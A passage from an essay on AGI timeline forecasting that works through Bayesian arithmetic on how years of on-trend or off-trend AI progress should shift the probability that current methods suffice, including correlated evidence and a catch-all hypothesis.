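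0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 58%

Capabilities then stay on trend for three years. Suppose that in each year this had a 90 percent chance if current methods suffice and a 60 percent chance if insights are missing. The odds in favour of current methods become

(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 3.4 to 1

That is a probability of 77 percent. If we hold the two ten-year chances fixed, the total rises to 0.77 × 0.8 + 0.23 × 0.36, or about 70 percent. This is a simplification, because after three years the ten-year window starts later, developers have more compute, and somebody may have found one of the insights.

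The result depends almost entirely on the likelihoods. If missing insights wouldn't affect the trend for several years, the trend has a 90 percent chance under both hypotheses. The odds then stay even and the total stays at 58 percent, however impressive the three years were. Using 80 percent instead of 60 raises the total only to 62 percent. Someone who treats rapid progress as strong evidence that nothing is missing is assuming that a gap would already have slowed AI down.

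A year off trend would change the estimate more than a year on trend. On the original figures, a year off trend has a 10 percent chance if current methods suffice and a 40 percent chance if insights are missing, so it cuts the odds that current methods suffice by a factor of four. Three years on trend followed by one off trend would leave the total at about 56 percent, slightly lower than at the start.

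Cubing 0.6 also assumes that each good year is independent evidence, which is doubtful because the missing insights might matter soon or much later. Suppose that, if insights are missing, these two cases are equally likely. A year on trend has a 30 percent chance if the insights matter soon and a 90 percent chance if they matter later, the same as when current methods suffice. The average chance for the first year is still 60 percent, but the chance of three good years in a row is now (0.027 + 0.729)/2, or about 38 percent, instead of 22 percent. The probability that current methods suffice then rises to 66 percent instead of 77, and the total to 65 percent instead of 70.

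More years on trend would then barely raise the probability that current methods suffice. Obstacles that would matter soon are already nearly ruled out, and progress so far would look the same with a distant obstacle as with none. In this example, the probability never rises above two thirds, even after decades on trend without AGI (though such a long wait would itself be evidence). To go higher, the forecaster would need evidence about the distant obstacles themselves, such as AI systems succeeding at work that takes years and has no clear score.

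The forecaster may also add a catch-all for possibilities not on the list. Suppose each of the two hypotheses starts at 45 percent and the catch-all gets the remaining 10 percent. The two hypotheses contribute 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.36, or about 52 percentage points. The catch-all adds between 0 and 10 points, depending on whether the unlisted possibility is an obstacle or a shortcut. The initial forecast is then between about 52 and 62 percent. Cotra's assumption that nothing arrives in such cases would put it at the bottom of that range.
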